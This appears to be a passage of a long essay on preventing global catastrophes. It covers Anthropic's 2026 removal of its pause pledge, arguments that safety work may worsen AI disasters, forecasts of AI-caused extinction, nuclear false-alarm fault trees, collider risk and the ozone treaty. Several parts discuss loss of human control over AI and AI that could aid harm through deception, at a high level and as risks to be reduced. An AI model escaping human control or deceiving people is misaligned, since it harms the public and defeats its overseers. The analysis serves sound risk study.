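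At a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept a poisonous liquid stable. The flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber that should have neutralised it was on standby. When water entered a tank on the night of 2 December 1984, the gas killed thousands of people. On paper the plant had several separate layers of protection, but the need to save money had weakened them all.

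Anthropic has already weakened one of its written safeguards. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the leading models. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

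The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A promise to stop is arguably most useful when stopping is expensive, and this one was dropped at such a time.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. The reason it gives is a coordination failure, and one company's promise was never a good remedy for that. The pledge was also never a fully external safeguard, because the people it was supposed to restrain could rewrite it. A law or agreement binding every developer would be harder to drop, though legislators can also give way to pressure.

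Regular testing partly solves the problem of physical safeguards failing unnoticed. Suppose a device breaks about once in ten years and nobody notices until someone tests it. If someone tests it once a year and makes any necessary repair, it is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly testing reduces this to about 0.4 per cent. Managers under pressure may cut the testing as well, which is a good reason to give the job to someone outside their control.

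### "A climb to Armageddon"

So far the trouble has come from safeguards that fail, mislead people or vanish. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "a climb to Armageddon?", argue that a safeguard can do harm by working. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so a friend who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same shape:

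1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect an AI system to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, the expected power of the system at its first failure is higher than without them.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion is that nobody should provide the safety measures. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not apply their argument to sterile instruments or maintenance checklists, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time. So even if they are right, they have not refuted the fourth premise of the argument from error for most ordinary technology.

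Cappelen and colleagues' third premise, that safety work leads to more powerful AI, is true of some of that work. A model that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes attracts customers and money, which pay for a more powerful model. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present gains in capability as progress in safety, and research of that kind does make AI more powerful. But the premise is false of measures that keep AI from becoming more powerful. In a forum discussion of *AI Safety*, one commenter objects that the measure many advocates want most is a pause. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument.

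The second premise depends on what happens after the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet can get up and try again, so withholding the chalk saves her only if the small fall makes her stop or become more careful. Otherwise she is injured now and killed on a later climb. The paper answers that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, but if nobody learns anything between climbs, the systems keep growing more powerful and the large disaster still happens after several smaller ones. Recommending early failure requires trusting people to heed it, and the paper doubts that people could apply such lessons fast enough.

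The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which rules out the main benefit that safeguards are supposed to have. If failure is certain, safety measures can only change when it happens. If it is uncertain, they can also make it less likely, and whether they are worth having depends on the numbers. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, while with them a failure would kill a million. If failure remains certain, the measures raise the expected deaths a hundredfold. If they reduce its chance to 1 in 200, the expected deaths fall to 5,000. They are worth having as long as the chance is below 1 in 100. The worse the later disaster, the lower the chance has to be, which is why Cappelen and colleagues say that safety would have to be nearly perfect.

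Safeguards may be unable to remove all risk, for two main reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become, and precise protection is harder to achieve than random damage. Even if some risk always remains, a society facing a steady risk of 0.05 per cent a year has a better than even chance of lasting 1,300 years, and in that time it could decide to stop building more powerful systems.

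The risk may also keep falling, in which case failure may never come, as with the yearly risk that halved every decade. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the loss of control over AI as a monthly chance of catastrophe, and assumes that what researchers learn about safety now will also lower that chance for later models.

More capable models raise the hazard, so the pace of development matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. Whether failure is certain therefore depends on how much protection a month of research provides, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges nobody has measured.

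## Whether such rare disasters can be estimated

That missing measurement is typical of the subject. No nuclear war between great powers, engineered pandemic or runaway AI system has devastated the planet, so there is no record from which to estimate the risk. This half of the tractability objection is strongest for AI.

### The case against the numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, but object to governments acting on these figures. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number alone is not enough. If two professors announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask how they knew.

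Forecasters usually estimate the chance of an event from past cases. A car insurer looks at thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, people have looked at the extinction of animal species and at the industrial revolution. Neither helps anyone judge whether engineers will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

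A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and the behaviour of governments, and no one has a comparable theory of either.

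That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why a good record doesn't help with very small probabilities. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the usual scoring rules barely penalise her. Judges would need something like a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

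A late-2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, which is published by a pro-technology environmental think tank, criticises talk of "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse. They want to see the steps by which AI would lead to mass deaths, and expect most of the dangers and remedies to look familiar. They also think the debate dwells too much on extinction, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

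Together these objections make a strong case against relying on any precise probability of extinction by AI. They are a weaker reason to do nothing, because a government that ignores a risk is also acting on an estimate of it. The economist Ezra Karger similarly says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied under their essay that, given the same uncertainty, they cannot be confident of that either.

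### How far the estimates diverge

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate, as well as "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate at predicting short-term events. Participants made forecasts, debated them for months and could revise them.

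FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median specialist put the chance of one by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. For extinction, the medians were 6 and 1 per cent respectively. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for a nuclear catastrophe (8 and 4 per cent) and by a factor of nearly six for one caused by AI (12 and 2.1 per cent).

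Opinions also differed widely within each group. On Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of the results, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while a quarter of the experts put it at 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter at 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. A comment under the forum post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* suggests a reason. Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one theory than the other. If a person who expects disaster and a person who expects safety both predict the world as it looks today, today's news gives neither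 a reason to change their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, but FRI had picked people who disagreed, so the gap overstates how far apart informed people usually are.

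By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. This is a modest reason to give the superforecasters' low figures less weight, since people who underestimate a technology's progress may also underestimate its dangers. But a forecaster can predict AI test scores badly and still be right that high scores won't lead to extinction.

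The tournament therefore supports the claim that well-informed people still disagree by factors of ten or more after months of argument, but it can't show who is right. One of its organisers, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had conceded beforehand that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. He made the point with two colleagues in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

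### The survey of 272 AI experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The panel came from 37 countries and went through three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

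The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the world carries on as usual. The highest average estimate, 21.5 per cent, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can help cause mass harm through means such as weapons design, hacking or deception. With pragmatic efforts, this estimate fell to 12 per cent. The estimate for harm from reckless competition between developers fell from about 17 to 7 per cent, and every risk stayed above 5 per cent.

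These results are averages of opinion, although TechTarget described them as "hard numbers". Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around the highest figure. This indicates how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, but does not measure how far such experts are from the truth. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which they may be especially inclined to worry about.

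The 18 figures also cannot be combined into one overall probability, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent likely by 2030 (1 − 0.9^18), but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way.

Different definitions of catastrophe may explain much of the gap between this survey and FRI's tournament. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but those estimates are for disasters that kill some 800 million people, while their own survey used a figure of one million. During a trial, they had to raise the survey's financial threshold tenfold because some AI risks already cost more than 10 billion dollars a year.

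The survey is useful for ranking dangers by how much specialists fear them, and it shows that they expect ordinary precautions to help. It is much weaker evidence that precautions do help. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a better filter. The comparison also lacks a clear baseline. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, companies try to make AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what a world without mitigation would look like.

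### A yearly figure for nuclear war by mistake

Nuclear war by mistake has never happened either, but its early stages have. Analysts can use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events would be enough, they add the rates of those events. If several conditions must all hold, they multiply the rate of the triggering event by the chance of each condition.

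*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for a war that begins when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. When one type of sensor seems to show a missile, American officers hold a conference to examine it. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. They bring in the president only if the threat still looks real. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American false alarm that had reached that stage and of one Russian false alarm that had, caused by a Norwegian rocket in 1995.

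They then had to estimate the chance of steps that have never happened. Their method begins by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then takes account of the record. If something has failed to happen in n opportunities, the average estimate of its probability is

1 / (n + 2).

A simplified calculation for the United States combines the parts. Six serious conferences in seven years is 0.86 a year, or about 32 over the 37 years the model covers. None of them reached the president, so the formula gives a chance of 1 in 34 that the next one will. A leader has faced such an alarm once, in Russia, and did not launch, so the formula gives a chance of 1 in 3 that the next leader would. Multiplying 0.86 by 1/34 and 1/3 gives an annual chance of a launch of about 0.008, or slightly less than 1 per cent.

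The full model covers both countries. It adds crises, when a single type of sensor might be enough to convince leaders, and terrorist explosions, which they might mistake for an attack. Each of its 10,000 runs drew every uncertain input from a range. The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of war a year, and the mean was 2 per cent. 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14.

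Even that range depends on debatable assumptions. The simplified calculation bases its 1 in 3 chance of launch on a single event. If leaders would launch in only 1 such case in 100, the yearly risk drops from 0.8 to about 0.025 per cent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is the weakest part of their method. Their alarm data were also already thirty years old, and they assumed that Russia's system works much like America's. The years without a war do little to narrow the estimate, because 37 such years rule out only an average risk above 8 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence.

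The figure also leaves out wars that start in other ways. A later paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, models 14 scenarios, only some of which involve false alarms.

Even so, the fault tree gives the Breakthrough authors what they asked for, a pathway whose steps people can inspect, and it is better suited to comparisons than to estimating the yearly risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the model's median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If only one country did so, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. If the model overstates leaders' readiness to launch thirtyfold, it does so both before and after the submarines move, so the proportional reduction hardly changes. The comparison would fail if the move created a danger that the model leaves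 out, such as a surprise attack by submarines that the other side no longer expected to come close.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Physicists who study the safety of particle colliders have sometimes given far smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. That is less likely than correctly guessing five random seven-digit numbers in a row.

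Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster gives the chance on the assumption that the calculation is right. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the expert's argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

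where the upright bar means "given that".

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if the report's argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster still happens is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

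If anything, a flaw rate of one in 1,000 is too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would need retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety argument for an American collider, the RHIC, had about thirty steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. *The Black Hole Case* recounts that, in another study of the same collider, a team of physicists described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 as a comfortable margin. They revised the figure to 1 in 50,000 after a critic pointed out problems.

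Ord and colleagues' own paper may contain an error of this kind. It cites the Castle Bravo test as a failed model and gives the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick now call false. Ord and colleagues foresaw such trouble, and point out that even someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that their whole approach is mistaken should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million (0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6).

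A hidden flaw in a risk estimate could mean that the true risk is higher or lower. An estimate of 30 per cent could be far off in either direction, but a large error in an estimate of one in a billion can only mean that the true risk is higher. Some chance of error always remains, but Ord and colleagues argue that safety arguments can still be good enough because combining independent ones reduces that chance. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the black holes to be a threat, although a shared mistake could defeat several at once, as it could with layers of safeguards.

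The correction's weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is almost always a guess. If someone made a mistake in proving that a dropped pencil can't destroy the world, the pencil would still be harmless. The correction matters only where people have some reason, apart from the failed proof, to think the disaster possible. It mainly guards against false reassurance. A regulator can use it to reject a claim like that of the Therac-25's makers, who put the probability of one failure at 4 in a billion, even if the regulator can't estimate the true risk. This limit supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong.

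### Histories that people survived

A record of survival can make a deadly risk look smaller than it is, because people can look back only on histories that they survived. Colliders have run for decades without destroying the Earth, but this is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems, since nobody would be alive to know if one had destroyed it.

The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider relied partly on the Earth's having survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem with this evidence. As Ord and colleagues explain, people would have the same evidence in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets, because any observers would live on planets that had survived.

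Philosophers disagree about how strongly past survival counts as evidence that the risk of extinction is low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world faces no risk of extinction and that it faces a risk of 1 per cent a year. A world with the 1 per cent risk has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 80 years, so on the ordinary way of reasoning, 80 years of survival should lower the probability of the dangerous world from 50 to about 31 per cent. On a stricter view, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because people could not have observed anything other than survival. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, defends the ordinary reasoning, but even on that reasoning, 80 years of survival leave a great deal of doubt.

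The effect is also much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed a third of humanity would leave most people alive to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is almost ordinary evidence about how likely one is.

Where the effect is large, researchers can look for evidence that does not depend on their own survival. If particle collisions often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom used this fact and models of how fast planets form to calculate that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year. Their calculation could itself be flawed. Craters on the Moon similarly help researchers judge the danger from asteroids, because an impact there leaves a record without killing anyone who might study it.

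### Precaution and its critics

Better methods narrow some estimates and show that others are guesses, but for many dangers no figure will satisfy everyone. Hans Jonas thought people should expect this, and in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979) he proposed that when humanity's survival is at stake, the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one. He reasoned that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody has the right to risk everyone's existence, including that of people not yet born. Missing a technology's greatest benefit also wouldn't end humanity, whereas its worst disaster would.

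In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb and four colleagues used probability to reach a similar rule. They distinguish ruin, which is permanent, from losses people can recover from. For example, a bet that triples a player's fortune 60 per cent of the time and otherwise takes everything multiplies the stake by 1.8 on average. After ten rounds the average fortune is more than 350 times what it was, but more than 99 per cent of players have nothing left (1 − 0.6^10). Comparing average losses with average gains therefore misleads anyone who must keep playing. Taleb and his colleagues want precaution only where harm could spread everywhere and never be undone, and recommend ordinary risk management for local harm such as a car crash.

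The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A ban on nuclear power prevents meltdowns, but it may keep coal plants open, and their smoke kills people every year. A rule against taking risks therefore forbids both the nuclear plant and the ban. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to give an answer only because people notice vivid dangers and overlook the less vivid ones.

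This objection defeats precaution as a rule for everyday risks, but it is weaker against the narrower versions. Jonas and Taleb are concerned with ruin, and usually only one of the options threatens it. Nobody has described how civilisation could end because biologists never built a mirror bacterium. Sunstein accepts a limited principle against catastrophe, under which people who cannot assign probabilities may choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided that they also count its costs and dangers.

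His objection is much stronger when either choice could lead to ruin. Some people fear that advanced AI will kill everyone, while others expect it to prevent a pandemic that might. If both predictions are plausible, we can't choose between them by following the instruction to prefer the bad prognosis.

Precaution also needs a test of plausibility, since anyone can invent a story in which a trivial act ends the world. Requiring a concrete pathway to disaster, as the Breakthrough piece does, can serve as that test, but it won't settle every case. Taleb and colleagues applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which they thought could harm ecosystems everywhere. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from such crops was less safe than other food. That finding is reassuring about food safety but only partly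 answers the worry about ecosystems.

### Safeguards that do not need an exact figure

A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. A risk researcher commenting on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends first working out what probability would change the decision. Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1 per cent a year, similarly now prefers a simple estimate because it is accurate enough to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

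If an accidental nuclear war would do 10 trillion dollars of damage, and a second communication line between a radar station and its headquarters would remove a tenth of the risk for 10 million dollars a year, the line pays for itself as long as the yearly risk is above 1 in 100,000. The low end of Barrett and colleagues' range, 0.02 per cent, is twenty times that, so people whose estimates fall anywhere in the range should all buy the line, even if they disagree by a factor of several hundred. If the line cost 10 billion dollars a year, the risk would have to be above 1 per cent, which lies inside the range, so the decision would depend on which estimate they accepted.

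A known pathway to disaster is enough to show where a safeguard belongs. For example, people could see that the lines to the Thule radar should not all run through one relay station without knowing the probability of war. The case for a safeguard is stronger if it also prevents small accidents that happen often enough to be counted. A software company that releases updates in stages can see within months whether fewer customers' machines crash.

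Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. The reader who told them that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low asked whether policies should also help if it is high. A government that bought only safeguards useful in a safe world would be relying on the low estimates. It would reject measures that are useful only if the danger is real, such as a stockpile of vaccine against a virus that may never escape.

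Unlike the second line to the radar station, a long halt to AI development could cause deaths if it delayed useful medicines, and it would be far more expensive. People who put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and people who put it at 0.12 per cent can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about such a halt, and neither group has evidence that should convince the other. A halt with a fixed end is easier to justify, provided researchers use the time to gather such evidence and the halt really can end.

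## Whether prevention is practical and worth its cost

A safeguard can be worth its cost at every plausible level of risk and still never get built. The other half of the tractability objection is that people can't carry out prevention on the scale that planetary risks require, or that prevention would achieve less than its supporters hope.

### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that Grey and Segerie explain in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply only before they know what harm it will do. A town that is still planning its heating can switch from gas to electricity by redrawing the plans, but thirty years later it would have to dig up the streets and replace every boiler.

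People who want safeguards in place before the first error have to choose them when they know least about which ones they need.

Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer technologies whose errors they could notice early and correct cheaply. A country that builds ten small power stations of different designs can abandon one that turns out badly, which it couldn't do if it had built a single giant station. Later correction can't repair a mistake that does all its damage at once, but his advice is a reason to avoid technologies that could cause one.

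Bostrom recommends influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it matters whether a vaccine comes before or after the virus it protects against. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) points out that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. He raises the possibility of a tax on AI's dangers, similar to a carbon tax, so that companies would gain from being careful.

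### How the world gave up CFCs

The history of the ozone layer is the best evidence that control can come late and still work. Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are hardly toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also putting CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

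Midgley had checked for the dangers he knew about. But CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe in a kitchen and also lets them last long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs over the Atlantic, wrote that their presence was "no conceivable hazard".

A year later, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, described the hazard in Nature. Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks CFCs apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

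The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but only a few countries followed, and producers resisted wider controls. The forecasts also changed. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 per cent, so a sceptic could reasonably have said then that the danger was shrinking with every report.

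In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent in roughly a decade. No model had predicted such a large loss. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Chemists later found that icy clouds in the polar winter make chlorine far more destructive to ozone.

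In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed while research aircraft were still taking the measurements that would settle whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole. As the evidence grew, governments tightened the treaty. Rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996, while poorer ones had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Eventually every member of the United Nations did.

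Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated that without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065.

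The Montreal Protocol survived even when factories violated its ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal factories.

The CFC industry had grown for half a century, yet it gave up its main products within about a decade, which shows that late control can work. But several things made this case easier than usual. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could develop substitutes and profit from selling them, although some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to cut back. The American government also calculated that preventing cancers at home was worth far more than the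 controls would cost, so it had reason to act even if other countries did not.

Carbon dioxide shares few of these advantages, since it comes from more than a billion vehicles as well as power stations, farms and factories. AI shares some of them. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but nobody sells a safe substitute that can do everything they do, and instruments can't detect a dangerous model from another continent as they did the illegal CFCs. Mirror bacteria are more like CFCs than either, because no company depends on them and most of their uses have a substitute.

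The world also had time to respond to ozone loss because industry's compounds contained chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys far more ozone atom for atom. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to deal with it.

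### Whether every country has to comply

The Montreal Protocol could begin with 24 countries because a few years of emissions from other countries did limited damage. If one laboratory's mistake could devastate the world, precautions in only 24 countries might not be enough.

Bostrom blames this weakness on what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it nearly impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this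 condition. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Full protection would require both closer policing within countries and a powerful world government. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software watches for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The world government would need enough power to make any state give up a dangerous technology. Because a discovery could spread within days, both the policing and the government might have to exist before the danger appeared.

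These measures target malice and would do less to prevent mistakes, since a technician who misreads a label looks much like one who reads it correctly. For technologies with a hidden danger, Bostrom thinks extra caution could help, but only if less careful people don't go on to develop the same technology. If every laboratory that signed the warning about mirror bacteria keeps its word but one that never signed creates them, the signatories will only have delayed the disaster.

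Critics reply that nobody has described a believable route to such a world. Governments would resist any power that threatened to rule them, and a monitoring officer could not tell harmless computer code from dangerous code by looking at it. The history of nuclear weapons supports their pessimism about governments. Bostrom himself observes that the superpowers feared annihilation for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament.

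Some people fear that a world government set up to prevent extinction could fall into the hands of a cruel movement. With no rival states left, nobody could show that a better system was possible. The mistake would be fatal because people who learned from it would not be free to correct it. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a world government would eliminate that risk but have a 0.3 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over a century, an 18 per cent chance of extinction would be replaced by a 26 per cent chance of permanent tyranny.

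Bostrom concedes that even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing it so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the information. He says he has not weighed all the arguments and isn't offering an overall verdict.

Bostrom's more modest proposals get less attention. Governments could run background checks on the staff of some laboratories and track dangerous materials. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. Bostrom warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, perhaps only for a while, but suggests it may be prudent to start with them. They resemble the small, correct decisions that von Neumann recommended when he could find no cure-all.

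Partial compliance can greatly reduce the risk from ordinary error. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of releasing a dangerous virus. The chance of at least one release in a year is about 10 per cent. If 90 of them install safeguards that cut their risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 2 per cent, even if the other ten do nothing. Most of the remaining risk comes from those ten, and the gain would be smaller if dangerous work moved to them to avoid the rules.

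Preventing mistakes is also easier for governments than ending a race, because a country that installs better filters protects its own citizens first, whether or not its rivals do the same. If it slows down a militarily useful technology, it may lose an advantage, so it has more reason to wait for the others.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. He called the technology almost completely good but said that people must watch it carefully. Chinese President Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination with the United States to prevent safety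 risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites China's state news agency.

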